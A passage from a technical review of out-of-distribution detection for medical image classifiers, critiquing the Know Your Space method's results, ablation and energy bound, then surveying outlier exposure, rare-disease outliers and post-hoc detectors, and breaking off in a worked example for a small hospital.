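| *Know Your Space* | Feature samples | Corrupted images | 97.1 | 83.1 | 99.9 | 94.2 |

The new method also had the best modality-shift score on all eight MedMNIST datasets, never below 96.6%, and the best novel-class score on seven. The exception was PathMNIST, where VOS++ scored 71.7% and the new method 71.2%, contrary to the published claim that the new method was best everywhere.

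Narayanaswamy and colleagues put the overall gain at 15 to 35 points. The gain over the strongest competitors is smaller but still substantial. Averaged over the ten datasets, the best single competitor for modality shifts was NDA, with 89.8% against 98.5% for the new method. For novel classes it was NDA++, with 70.7% against 86.5%.

The reported results for G-ODIN, one of the baselines, are unreliable. The main table lists its average as 49.0% for the retinal scan classifier, but the seven detailed results behind that average have a mean of 95.0%. If the detailed results are correct, the new method's advantage over G-ODIN there is 4.6 points instead of 50.6. G-ODIN's averages also differ from the detailed results on most of the other MedMNIST datasets, where some are higher and others are lower.

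More seriously, the comparison lacks an ordinary classifier scored with plain energy. G-ODIN is the only detector without inlier or outlier training, and it changes the network in other ways. The experiments therefore compare ways of calibrating a detector, but they don't measure how much calibration improves detection over an unmodified classifier.

### What the novel-class averages contain

The skin dataset's novel-class score of 83.1% is an average over three test sets, and the method's advantage was very uneven across them.

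| Test images | VOS (%) | NDA (%) | *Know Your Space* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out skin diseases | 75.0 | 65.4 | 74.0 |
| Healthy skin | 61.3 | 67.1 | 81.6 |
| Random crops of ISIC 2019 photographs | 80.5 | 82.7 | 93.9 |

On the held-out diseases, the new method performed about the same as VOS. Its area under the precision-recall curve was slightly higher, at 67.7% against 65.3%, according to the supplement to *Exploring Inlier and Outlier Specification for Improved Medical OOD Detection*. These diseases test the problem that matters most to a dermatologist, which is detecting an unlisted disease that looks like a listed one.

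The random crops contributed most to the average. A crop can have a different magnification from a normal photograph, or it can lack the lesion's border. A detector can use those cues without recognising that a disease is new.

The colorectal average has a different problem, which is that one of its three novel-class sets contains 1,350 images that Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe as colorectal adenocarcinoma. The epithelium of that tumour is one of the classifier's six training classes, so by the label rule these images are familiar, or at most a covariate shift. The AUROC of 96.1% means that the detector nearly always gave them higher outlier scores than the ordinary test images. Narayanaswamy and colleagues count this as a success, but it would be a failure for a pathologist who wanted the classifier to work on new images of the same tumour.

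Another of the three sets contains breast tissue. The paper's definition treats an image of another organ as a modality shift, but here breast slides count as a novel class. VOS did better than the new method on them, at 96.0% against 92.5%.

The held-out colorectal classes give the clearest evidence for the method. It detected mucus, normal colon lining and slide background with an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 84.2% for VOS and 79.4% for NDA. On MedMNIST, where the novel classes are all held out from the same dataset, the method also had large leads on blood cells and kidney cells. It can therefore help with near-OOD inputs, but the skin result shows that a high average across datasets doesn't guarantee help on a particular diagnosis.

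### Altered images as inliers

NDA and NDA++ differ only in their inliers, so comparing them shows the effect of adding AugMix images to an energy loss. Unlike ordinary AugMix training, this acts directly on the energy, because the inlier term penalizes any altered image whose energy is above −20.

| Dataset | Modality shift: NDA (%) | Modality shift: NDA++ (%) | Novel class: NDA (%) | Novel class: NDA++ (%) |
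|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 98.7 | 59.0 | 67.5 | 72.3 |
| ISIC 2019 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| BloodMNIST | 96.2 | 95.8 | 66.0 | 53.5 |
| PathMNIST | 96.1 | 61.1 | 37.4 | 57.0 |
| DermaMNIST | 95.2 | 80.0 | 51.2 | 69.9 |
| OCTMNIST | 92.8 | 94.4 | 51.0 | 75.2 |
| TissueMNIST | 81.1 | 70.2 | 42.3 | 58.8 |
| OrganAMNIST | 70.2 | 96.2 | 44.4 | 75.6 |
| OrganSMNIST | 94.0 | 92.9 | 83.9 | 88.1 |
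| OrganCMNIST | 93.2 | 94.2 | 83.8 | 81.5 |

With AugMix inliers, detection of modality shifts got worse on seven of the ten datasets, and detection of novel classes got better on eight. On average, detection fell by 7.5 points for modality shifts and rose by 10.8 for novel classes.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues expect altered inliers to do harm through over-generalisation, their term for a network learning to accept too much. In a talk, they add that inliers should protect the network from shortcuts and outliers should stop it from over-generalising. But over-generalisation should also worsen detection of novel classes, and in most cases that detection improved.

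The two largest losses, both on colorectal tissue (once at full size and once in the shrunken version), suggest a more specific cause. Tissue is mostly texture, so an image of fat that has been cut up and shuffled still looks like fat, except at the seams. When AugMix images are inliers, a strange colour no longer marks an image as an outlier, and the seams may be the best cue left for recognising the shuffled images. A detector that relies on seams could miss a chest X-ray, which has none. In a CT scan, shuffling also destroys the anatomy, which gives the network something more useful to learn. On the three CT sets, the change ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 26.

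This explanation is a guess that nobody seems to have tested. A developer could test it by smoothing the seams and checking whether the detector's performance recovers.

The effect of altered inliers also depends on the outliers. With feature samples as outliers, adding AugMix images improved detection of modality shifts on six datasets and worsened it on four, and the counts for novel classes were the same. The results don't support a general rule that altered images make bad inliers, but they show that an inlier set can undo most of the benefit of an outlier set that worked well without it.

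### What the ablation shows

An ablation compares versions of a method with parts removed or exchanged. Narayanaswamy and colleagues ran one on ISIC 2019 and averaged the AUROC over all eight test sets.

| Inliers | Outliers | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | None | 71.3 |
| Latent | None | 72.2 |
| Pixel | Latent | 61.5 |
| Pixel | Pixel | 77.3 |
| Latent | Pixel | 91.8 |

Latent inliers alone improved detection only slightly, and the large improvement came only when they were combined with corrupted images. This is the main evidence that the combination matters.

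The 61.5% in the third row does not fit the main results. Pixel inliers with latent outliers should be VOS++, which scored 78.0% on modality shifts and 75.6% on novel classes, with a mean of 77.1% over the eight individual tests. The 61.5% matches plain VOS instead, and the 77.3% in the next row matches plain NDA, so "pixel inliers" in those two rows seems to mean unaltered training images.

The difference affects one of the paper's conclusions. Narayanaswamy and colleagues say that with pixel inliers, corrupted images are consistently better outliers than feature samples, and in the ablation they lead by nearly 16 points. With AugMix inliers, the lead on skin lesions shrinks to 0.8 points (77.9% against 77.1%). On modality shifts, NDA++ was worse than VOS++ on three of the ten datasets, including the full-size colorectal images.

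The ablation also lacks a version with corrupted images as outliers and no inlier term. Compared with NDA, the new method both adds the feature samples and removes the training images from the inlier term. If the training images were harmful there, removing them might explain much of the improvement, and the feature samples little of it.

The published results also don't include repeated training runs, so they don't show how much the scores would change with a different random seed. The standard deviations in the earlier version describe how much the AUROC varied between test sets. Still, the 14-point gap here between NDA and the new method is unlikely to be chance alone.

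### The energy bound does not explain the gain

Narayanaswamy and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for using tail samples as inliers. They assume Gaussian features with class means $\mu_k$, shared covariance $\Sigma$ and class frequencies $\beta_k$. Under that assumption, they write the energy of a feature vector $h$ for class $k$ as

$$E(h, k) = -\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k - \log \beta_k$$

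From this they derive a lower bound on the energy of a tail sample $t$:

$$E(t) > -\log \sum_k \exp\!\Big(-E(\mu_k, k) + \tfrac{1}{2}(t-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(t+\mu_k)\Big)$$

Training lowers the energy of the tail samples. The researchers conclude that it must also shrink the difference $t - \mu_k$, pulling the samples towards the class means and helping the network generalise.

The bound is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The right-hand side decreases as the term containing $t - \mu_k$ increases, so training a model to lower the bound would increase that term.

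The class means actually cancel out. The product in the bound expands to $\tfrac{1}{2}t^\top\Sigma^{-1}t - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$, and the energy at the mean is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k - \log\beta_k$. Substituting both leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}t^\top\Sigma^{-1}t + \log\beta_k$ in each exponent. Since the class frequencies add up to one, the whole bound reduces to

$$E(t) > -\tfrac{1}{2}\, t^\top \Sigma^{-1} t$$

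This depends only on the sample's distance from the origin of the feature space and contains no information about its distance to any class.

In a one-dimensional example, two equally common classes are centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Under the Gaussian assumption, the energy at the centre of the second class is −3.8. A tail sample of that class at 6, on the side away from the first class, has an energy of −12.8, so moving it to the class centre would raise its energy by 9. A tail sample at 0, between the classes, has an energy of 4.5, so moving it to the centre would lower its energy. Some tail samples are therefore pulled towards the mean, while others are pulled away from it.

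The derivation also assumes that the Gaussian model determines the energy, but matching the network's class probabilities to that model fixes only the differences between the logits. It doesn't fix the offset shared by all the logits, which the margin terms change.

### Which weights the inlier loss can change

Even with a correct bound, training would need some way to move the features. A tail sample is already a feature vector, so its energy depends only on the classifier's last layer. If training treats the sample as a fixed input, as is usual for points drawn from a queue of stored features, the inlier loss can change only that layer's weights and biases, not the sample, the class mean or the features of any image.

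Raising every bias in the last layer equally can easily satisfy the inlier margin, because it lowers the energy of every input, including corrupted images. The outlier loss, which acts on the whole network, then has to raise the energy of the corrupted images. Under this method, the features change only in response to the classification loss and the corrupted images.

In NDA, by contrast, the inlier loss trains the whole network, so the features can learn to respond to any difference between an untouched training image and a corrupted one. Some of those differences may be useless for new inputs, which could be why removing the training images from the inlier term helps. Confirming this would require the control missing from the ablation.

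Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe the tail samples as especially challenging inliers, which is hard to reconcile with how little these samples differ from ordinary ones in a high-dimensional feature space. The WideResNet has 128 features, so the 64th least likely of 10,000 points lies about 13.1 standard deviations from the centre, compared with 11.3 for a typical point. That extra distance is spread over 128 directions, so along any one of them the tail samples vary only about 16% more than ordinary points. With ResNet-50's 2,048 features, the difference is about 4%. The covariance estimate for skin lesions must also be rough, since it has about two million separate entries and the queues hold only 5,000 vectors.

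The tail samples for the full-size images are therefore close to random draws from the class. Replacing them with random draws would show whether the selection matters.

The same geometry puts the VOS baseline at a disadvantage. A linear last layer cannot make energy rise on average away from a class centre. If the training images of a class have an average energy of −20, the tail samples around them must average about −20 or lower, so they cannot reach the outlier margin of −7. Narayanaswamy and colleagues used the same margin loss and plain energy score for all the calibrated methods, apparently without the extra network that lets the original VOS compensate.

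Holding the loss fixed makes the comparison neater, but it gives VOS a task that its last layer can't perform, whereas the layer can easily label the tail samples as inliers. Part of the contrast between the two methods may therefore come from this mismatch rather than from a general advantage of latent inliers over latent outliers.

The VOS variants also introduced their outliers later, at epoch 40, while corrupted images were present from the start. Training on the full-size datasets lasted 50 epochs, so the feature-space outliers were active for only about the last ten.

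### Small images and settings chosen by accuracy

Eight of the ten datasets use 28-pixel images. At that size, images lose much of the fine detail that separates one skin disease from another, and the classifier is less accurate too. The new method's balanced accuracy, which corrects for uneven class sizes, was 60.9% on DermaMNIST and 81.7% on full-size images of skin lesions.

Novel classes were not always harder to detect in smaller images. The AUROC on held-out diseases was 75.5% for DermaMNIST, which has small images, and 74.0% for ISIC 2019, which has larger ones. For colorectal tissue, it was 71.2% on the small images and 94.1% on the large ones, but the networks differed and the held-out classes may have too, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of resolution.

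The small images also make the modality test easier in most cases, because the datasets differ in broad colour and brightness. The exception was telling retinal scans from kidney cells. With a classifier trained on kidney cells, NDA scored 13.7%, which means it usually rated the retinal scans as more familiar than the kidney images. The new method scored 77.6% and every other method scored below 50%, but the same detector reached 99.6% to 100% on the other six sets.

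Narayanaswamy and colleagues chose the margins and loss weights by accuracy on ISIC 2019 alone, then used them on every dataset. Their results suggest that accuracy may be almost useless for predicting detection performance. On skin lesions, NDA++ and the new method had the same balanced accuracy, 81.7%, but NDA++ had an average AUROC of 77.9% and the new method 91.8%.

*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) shows that the ranking of leading detectors on OpenOOD depends on which outliers are used to tune them. So a developer who tuned a detector for skin images on X-rays could end up with the wrong settings for skin diseases missing from the classifier's list.

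The accuracy figures partly support the claim that the method loses little accuracy on ordinary images. Across the six methods, balanced accuracy ranged from 79.4% to 81.7% on skin lesions and from 99.1% to 99.9% on colorectal tissue. The new method tied for best on skin lesions and was worst on colorectal tissue. On kidney cells it scored 66.0%, compared with 69.5% for VOS. The comparison again lacks an ordinary classifier, and none of these figures covers known diseases with a changed appearance, where outlier exposure was harmful.

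### A new hospital as something to flag

Camelyon-17 contains slides of breast tissue, with and without tumour, from five hospitals. Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained on slides from four hospitals and used those from the fifth as the OOD set. The classes are the same in every hospital, so this is a covariate shift, much like the melanoma from the new camera.

In this evaluation, a detector succeeds if it flags images from the new hospital. The AUROC was 87.4% for the new method, 79.5% for VOS++, 43.4% for VOS, 36.5% for NDA++ and 28.2% for NDA. Gutbrod and colleagues treat covariate-shifted medical images as in-distribution in their benchmarks, and under that rule the ranking would be reversed.

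Whether the flags are useful depends on how accurate the classifier is at the fifth hospital, which the paper does not report.

The result also fits poorly with the stated purpose of the inliers. In the earlier version, Narayanaswamy and colleagues say that a detector should accept "meaningful variations" of the training data, and they present latent inliers as a controlled way to achieve this. Images from a new hospital with the same diagnoses are a natural example of such a variation, yet the detector with latent inliers rejected them more reliably than any other detector.

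Among the baselines, feature-space outliers beat corrupted images on this test, as Narayanaswamy and colleagues observe in the talk, but the best method also uses corrupted images. With the same outliers, replacing training images with feature-space samples as inliers raised the AUROC from 28.2% to 87.4%. The detector went from usually scoring images from the new hospital as more familiar than those from the old ones to usually scoring them as less familiar.

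One possible reason is that NDA's inlier term acts on the features and may make them less sensitive to differences between hospitals, since the training images come from four of them. The loss on the feature samples cannot do this because it stops at the last layer. The features would then remain sensitive to staining and scanner, and the detector would flag a change in either. If so, this inlier loss succeeds on this test because it cannot change the features.

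### One group's results

All the published evidence for the method comes from the same group. An earlier workshop paper, *Improved Medical Out-of-Distribution Detectors For Modality and Semantic Shifts* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues), reported the gain of 15 to 35 points on MedMNIST alone. The later versions added the full-size datasets but reused many of the same figures, so they don't separately confirm the result.

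Narayanaswamy and colleagues released their code in June 2023, but there seems to be no published independent replication. The benchmarks by Gutbrod and colleagues don't provide one, because all 24 methods they compare are applied to a classifier after training, while Narayanaswamy and colleagues' method changes the training itself. A replication could start with full-size skin images and add three comparisons: an ordinary classifier scored with plain energy, corrupted images with no inlier term, and random feature draws in place of tail samples.

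## When representative outliers are scarce: few examples, rare diseases and hospital data

A network can learn what an unlisted disease looks like from real examples, but not from corrupted images or sampled features, which are easy to generate. Many hospitals have at least a few real examples, and how much these help depends on what they have in common with the outliers that arrive later.

### A handful of outliers can be enough for photographs

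In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) studied anomaly detection by treating one CIFAR-10 class, such as ships, as normal and the other nine as anomalies in the test. The network in that example trained on images of ships and images from the web.

They compared two ways of using the outliers. An ordinary two-class classifier separates ships from web images with a flat boundary in feature space. A hypersphere classifier draws a ball around the normal images instead. For an image with features $z$, its loss is

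$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} \|z\|^2 & \text{for a normal image} \\ -\log\big(1 - e^{-\|z\|^2}\big) & \text{for an outlier} \end{cases}$$

At a squared distance of 0.1 from the centre, the loss is 0.1 for a normal image and 2.35 for an outlier. At a squared distance of 3, it is 3 for a normal image and 0.05 for an outlier. Without outliers, the loss only pulls normal images towards the centre, which is an older method called Deep SVDD.

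The table gives AUROC averaged over each dataset's classes. The method in the last column uses no training images from the task. It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check, for example, whether a picture fits "a photo of a ship" better than "a photo of something".

| Dataset | Deep SVDD, no outliers (%) | Hypersphere, all outliers (%) | Two-class, all outliers (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
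| CIFAR-10 | 64.8 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 98.5 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 61.1 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| Bird species | 59.0 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 97.1 |
| Textures | 56.8 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 90.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 59.0 |

On photographs, very few outliers are enough for most of the gain. On ImageNet, a two-class classifier trained with about 256 random outliers beat the best earlier method that used no outliers, which scored 91.6%. The hypersphere method did better when outliers were very scarce, but the two-class classifier overtook it at 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet and the bird images.

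Liznerski and colleagues also trained with a single outlier, using an evolutionary search to find the most and least helpful images. On ten ImageNet classes, the best image gave the hypersphere an AUROC of 79.3%, while the worst gave the two-class classifier 26.3%, far below chance. These figures show the possible range, but a developer couldn't find the best image this way because the search used test results to choose the images. Outliers with colours similar to those of the normal images were more common among the worst choices.

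The detectors needed more outliers when several classes together counted as normal, a setting closer to that of a classifier for several diseases. Adding web images hardly helped on MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with small defects. With all of ImageNet as outliers, the hypersphere reached about 70% and the two-class classifier 66%, while a detector designed for such defects reached about 99%.

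This is probably because a network can tell a screw from a cat without looking at the thread, so it needn't learn the details that reveal a damaged screw. But to tell a ship from random photographs, it has to learn what ships look like, which also helps it reject trucks. Detecting a skin disease that is missing from the training classes is more like detecting a damaged screw, because the visible differences can be small.

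CLIP's scores have a similar limit. The model had already trained on 400 million image-text pairs, which probably included many of the objects in these tests, and it did badly on handwritten digits. A hospital could expect comparable results only from a model that had learned to recognise the diseases its patients have.

### Rare skin diseases as training outliers

Most skin conditions are rare individually but common as a group. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used 14,427 cases, in which 26 conditions had at least 100 cases each. The other 199 made up 22% of all cases, and some had only one.

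The classifier learned the 26 common conditions. Guha Roy and colleagues divided the rare ones into three groups that did not overlap, with 68 conditions for training, 66 for validation and 65 for testing. The photographs all came from the same 17 clinics, so the detector could gain little by recognising which camera or collection a photograph came from. This makes the test stricter than most of those on web images.

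Their method gives each rare training condition its own output, alongside the 26 common ones. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{group}}(x)$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct condition, and $p_{\text{group}}$ is the total probability of the group it belongs to, common or rare. The OOD score is the total probability of the rare group.

Suppose that, for a rare training case, the network gives the right condition a probability of 0.15, the other rare conditions 0.45 in total, and eczema 0.40. The first term is 1.90. The second, before weighting, is only 0.51 because the network has already put most of the probability in the right group. A new disease at test time has no correct output, but its OOD score can still be high if it looks a little like several rare conditions.

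The table gives averages over five training runs of the same network.

| Use of the rare training cases | AUROC (%) | Accuracy on common conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, softmax score | 72.1 | 69.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9 | 68.2 |
| One class for all outliers | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| One class per rare condition | 78.3 | 75.6 |
| The same, with the group term at λ = 0.1 | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| The same, with the group term at λ = 1 | 71.3 | 50.5 |

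Outlier exposure with 1,111 real cases of unlisted diseases improved results by less than one point. Giving the outliers their own classes helped more and accounted for most of the overall improvement. The group term added only 1.1 points, about as much as results varied between runs, and weighting it too heavily ruined the classifier.

The effect on accuracy depended on how the network was pretrained. With three other kinds of pretraining, the full method had a higher AUROC than using a single outlier class, but its accuracy was 2.3 to 5.3 points lower. Guha Roy and colleagues suggest that accuracy was lower because they stopped training when detection was best.

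Even the best single network was far from reliable, with an FPR95 of 65.9%. An ensemble of five networks raised the AUROC to 83.0%.

Detection improved steadily with more outliers:

| Rare training conditions | Cases | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72.1 |
| 17 | 230 | 73.1 |
| 34 | 483 | 77.4 |
| 51 | 768 | 78.7 |
| 68 | 1,111 | 79.4 |

The number of conditions rose with the number of cases, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. But 230 cases helped very little here, whereas about the same number of random photographs had been enough on ImageNet.

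These cases are expensive to collect because several dermatologists have to diagnose each patient before anyone knows that the disease is rare. If 22% of patients have a rare disease, finding 1,111 rare cases means diagnosing about 5,100 patients. Validation and testing require additional rare cases.

Guha Roy and colleagues also assign each mistake a penalty. The penalty is 1 for misdiagnosing a known disease or giving an unlisted disease a known label. It is 0.5 for flagging a known disease, since the patient can still see a doctor. If the classifier is right on 75% of known diseases, flagging has a lower average penalty than diagnosing once the chance of an unlisted disease exceeds 20%. At exactly 20%, the average penalty is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 for a diagnosis and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for a flag.

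The ensemble's total cost was lowest at a threshold that caught 92% of the rare cases. But rare cases made up 44% of the test set, twice their share of the whole collection. With a smaller share of rare cases, the lowest-cost threshold would probably flag fewer patients.

### A few scans of one disease may not help with another

Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2023) tried far smaller outlier sets in *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images*. They trained a classifier on 2,343 cross-sectional scans to recognise healthy retinas and three forms of age-related macular degeneration. For training outliers, they used between 1 and 16 scans of each of three diseases outside those four classes: diabetic macular oedema, retinal vein occlusion and Stargardt disease.

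When all outliers shared a single class, training on Stargardt scans alone improved detection of diabetic macular oedema by at most 3.3%. Training on oedema scans alone changed detection of Stargardt disease by between −2.5% and 1.0%.

Araújo and colleagues attribute this to the signs of each disease. Oedema and vein occlusion both cause fluid in the retina, as does one of the known forms of macular degeneration. Without outliers, the classifier can learn to assign every scan with fluid to that form. A few scans of another disease that causes fluid correct this, but scans of Stargardt disease don't help because it doesn't cause fluid.

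When training included four scans of each unlisted disease, the choice of detection score mattered at least as much as the outliers. The cosine score in the table measures the angle between an image's features and the nearest class average. The far-OOD images are ordinary photographs of the retina.

| Score | Near-OOD, no outliers (%) | Near-OOD, 12 scans (%) | Far-OOD, no outliers (%) | Far-OOD, 12 scans (%) |
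|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 70.6 | 81.1 | 61.4 | 62.3 |
| Cosine distance in feature space | 85.1 | 91.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Probability of the outlier class | – | 93.5 | – | 67.1 |

Switching from entropy to cosine distance, with no outliers, improved detection more than adding the 12 outlier scans and keeping the entropy score. The outlier class did best on the unlisted diseases but poorly on retinal photographs, which look nothing like the scans it was trained to reject.

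The near-OOD figures in the last two rows were also measured on the same three diseases that supplied the training outliers. *Automated echocardiography view classification and quality assessment with recognition of unknown views* calls such classes "known unknowns". A score of 93.5% on them is useful to a clinic that expects those diseases, but it doesn't predict how well the detector would catch a fourth disease.

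### An outlier class compared with outlier exposure

A separate outlier class worked better than outlier exposure on skin conditions and, for unlisted diseases, on retinal scans. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) made the same comparison on photographs of apple leaves, with four diseases and healthy leaves as the classes. The training outliers were 1,600 varied photographs from ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them.

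| Method | Accuracy (%) | Cars, AUROC (%) | Textures, AUROC (%) | Flowers, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no outliers | 93.4 | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Separate yes/no output per class, no outliers | 94.2 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy margins | 92.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Outlier class | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Shah treats the outlier class as an upper limit because it needs labelled outliers, but outlier exposure and the energy margins used the same 1,600 images and also needed them to be labelled as outliers. A more serious problem with the comparison is that the network with the outlier class was trained from ImageNet weights, while the other two methods fine-tuned a finished apple classifier at a low learning rate. The network with the outlier class also had separate yes/no outputs, which helped even without outliers.

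The baseline for flowers is also uncertain, because the results table gives 0.415 and the discussion gives 0.58. The two add up to almost 1, as they would if one calculation had reversed the sign of the score.

This outlier class worked well on far-OOD images, unlike the retinal classifier, perhaps because the outliers used to train it were so varied. However, none of the test sets contains apple leaves with an unlisted disease. Shah removed the rarer disease classes to simplify the task, but they would have made the most useful near-OOD test.

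Small datasets can also make outlier exposure unstable. Shah could not reliably train a classifier with outliers from the start on roughly 10,000 images, and had to add them after the classifier was already trained. When the outlier term had too much weight and the learning rate was too high, the network gave low-confidence predictions for ordinary leaves too.

### Detectors that lead on photographs can fail on medical images

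A hospital without example outliers might choose a detector that needs no retraining. Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 such detectors on three medical classifiers. One classifier separates dividing cells from lookalikes in stained tissue, one recognises surgical instruments, and the third is the Alzheimer's classifier for brain MRI.

Each classifier has three kinds of test data. For the tissue classifier, the covariate-shifted images come from other scanners, the near-OOD images mostly show other tumours, and the far-OOD images show cells from unrelated medical tests. The table gives the near-OOD AUROC for six of the detectors.

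| Detector | Tissue (%) | Instruments (%) | Brain MRI (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns, feature distances at several layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 |
| ViM, features and logits | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| MDS, feature distance at one layer | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |
| ASH | 56.0 | 40.2 | 76.5 | 57.6 |
| Softmax | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

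ASH was among the strongest detectors on ImageNet, but here it was not far above chance, and the energy score was slightly below chance. This can happen when a classifier is more confident on unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones. The instrument classifier's average confidence was 79% when it identified a grasper in ordinary images, but 94% when it gave that label to robotic instruments absent from its training data.

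The winner, MDSEns, mainly responds to changes in appearance. On tissue images, it detected those from other scanners with an AUROC of 99.2%, higher than its score for other tumours. It did much worse on a different tumour from the same scanner and laboratory, where only the class had changed. If a hospital bought a new scanner and wanted to keep using its classifier, MDSEns would flag almost every image.

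MDSEns also needs outliers to set the weight of each layer. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned all the detectors on validation images from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images. A hospital with no such images might get lower scores.

The results favour scores based on features, as does the cosine result on retinal scans. But not every feature score beats softmax. On skin conditions, a distance like the one in MDS reached 68.1%, compared with 72.1% for softmax. Guha Roy and colleagues think that some conditions had too few cases to estimate reliably how their features vary.

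### Comparing a new image with data that stays in place

Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, use no auxiliary outliers. They compare each new image directly with the training data, on the assumption that an unusual image is easier to separate from the rest. The training data can stay with the developer and the new image with the hospital:

1. Both sides start with the same network.
2. The hospital trains its copy to label its one image "new", while the developer trains another copy to label the training images "old".
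3. The developer averages the two sets of weights, giving the hospital's copy 20% and its own 80%.
4. They repeat this until the combined network has labelled the new image correctly five times in a row and labels at least 85% of the training images correctly.

The number of rounds is the score, and a low number marks the image as out-of-distribution. If each side takes one training step per round, averaging is equivalent to training on a combined batch of, say, 32 training images and 8 copies of the new one. In practice, each side takes more steps to reduce communication, so the equivalence is approximate.

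The network could memorise the new image, and then every image would look unusual. Random crops, flips and similar changes make memorising harder, and on skin photographs they raised the AUROC by 13.7 points. Comparing the image only with training images of its predicted class also helped, especially at the 95% operating point.

In the first three tests, the outliers were chest X-rays showing pacemakers, skin photographs showing rulers, and ultrasound scans with text on them. These features don't change the diagnosis, so the tests measure how well a detector finds covariate shifts. The method's average AUROC was 79.5%, compared with 74.0% for CIDER, the best competitor.

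On the near-OOD tissue images from Gutbrod and colleagues, the method averaged 69.0%, against 64.5% for the next best. On the tumour from the same scanner and laboratory, it reached only 61.2%, while ViM reached 65.0%. This tumour is the closest test here to an unlisted disease photographed with the usual camera, and comparing the image with the original training data did not help.

Each image takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes. At 4 minutes each, 200 images would take more than 13 hours if the system handles them one at a time. Keeping images in place also doesn't guarantee privacy, since weights trained on one patient's image might reveal something about that image.

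### A worked choice for a small hospital

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 skin photographs of six diseases and no outlier set. It can still find outliers in several places.

| Possible outliers | What the detector might learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays and other stray images from its archive | To reject the wrong kind of image, perhaps by colour alone | No help with unlisted skin diseases |
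| Web photographs | To reject everyday objects, or just the look of web pictures | Flagging known diseases photographed on a phone |
| Corrupted copies of its own photographs | To reject broken structure and strange colours | Flagging known diseases in unusual lighting |
| Other diseases from a public skin collection | Signs of those diseases, or just another camera | Flagging known diseases from that camera |
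| Generated pictures of unlisted diseases | Signs of disease, or traces of the image generator | Pictures that really show a known disease |
| Unlisted diseases from its own records | Signs of those diseases on the usual camera | Little help with dissimilar diseases |

If the hospital uses a public collection, it should also include that collection's photographs of the six known diseases, with their labels. Differences between cameras then no longer separate inliers from outliers, and the classifier is also trained to diagnose images from that collection. Corrupted copies could be combined with latent inliers, as in *Know Your Space*, but the evidence for combining them comes from one research group.

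The hospital's own rare cases are the most informative, and they are probably more useful for testing than for training. Suppose a search of its records finds 240 cases of 24 unlisted diseases. Guha Roy and colleagues gained only about one point by training on a similar number of cases, but without test cases the hospital couldn't tell whether any method worked. It could keep 12 of the diseases for the final test, use 6 to choose settings and train on the remaining 6.

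If the records contain no such cases, the hospital can train on five of its six diseases and treat the sixth as unlisted, repeating this for each disease in turn. This needs no new images, but the results may be too optimistic or too pessimistic, because a common disease may be easier or harder to tell apart from the training diseases than a rare one.

Before adding any outliers, the hospital should test the classifier it already has with softmax, energy and a feature distance. It can then fine-tune a copy with outliers and compare the two on four sets of images, none of them used in training:

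- ordinary photographs of the six diseases, from other patients
- photographs of the six diseases from another camera or clinic, with confirmed diagnoses
- unlisted skin diseases that were not among the training outliers
- stray images of kinds that were not among the training outliers

The hospital should check false flags separately for each disease. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, a classifier trained on melanomas and moles was about as confident on two unlisted kinds of keratosis as on melanomas, so a threshold strict enough to reject the keratoses would have rejected many melanomas too. An average across diseases can hide a high false-flag rate for one of them. If a detector flags 50 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, the overall rate is 5%, but if 30 of those flags fall on the 100 melanomas in the set, the rate for melanomas is 30%.

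Detection rates measured on small groups are imprecise. If the detector catches 30 of 40 unlisted cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%. Guha Roy and colleagues had only 46 test cases from patients with the darkest skin types, too few to show whether detection worked equally well for those patients.

We can use the dermatology study's cost scheme to turn these measurements into a decision. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have unlisted diseases, 600 have known diseases photographed with the usual camera, and 300 have known diseases photographed with a new one. The classifier is right for 80% of the patients with known diseases, whichever camera was used.

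| | Before outlier training | After outlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted diseases caught | 30 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Known diseases flagged, usual camera | 30 of 600 | 30 of 600 |
| Known diseases flagged, new camera | 30 of 300 | 120 of 300 |

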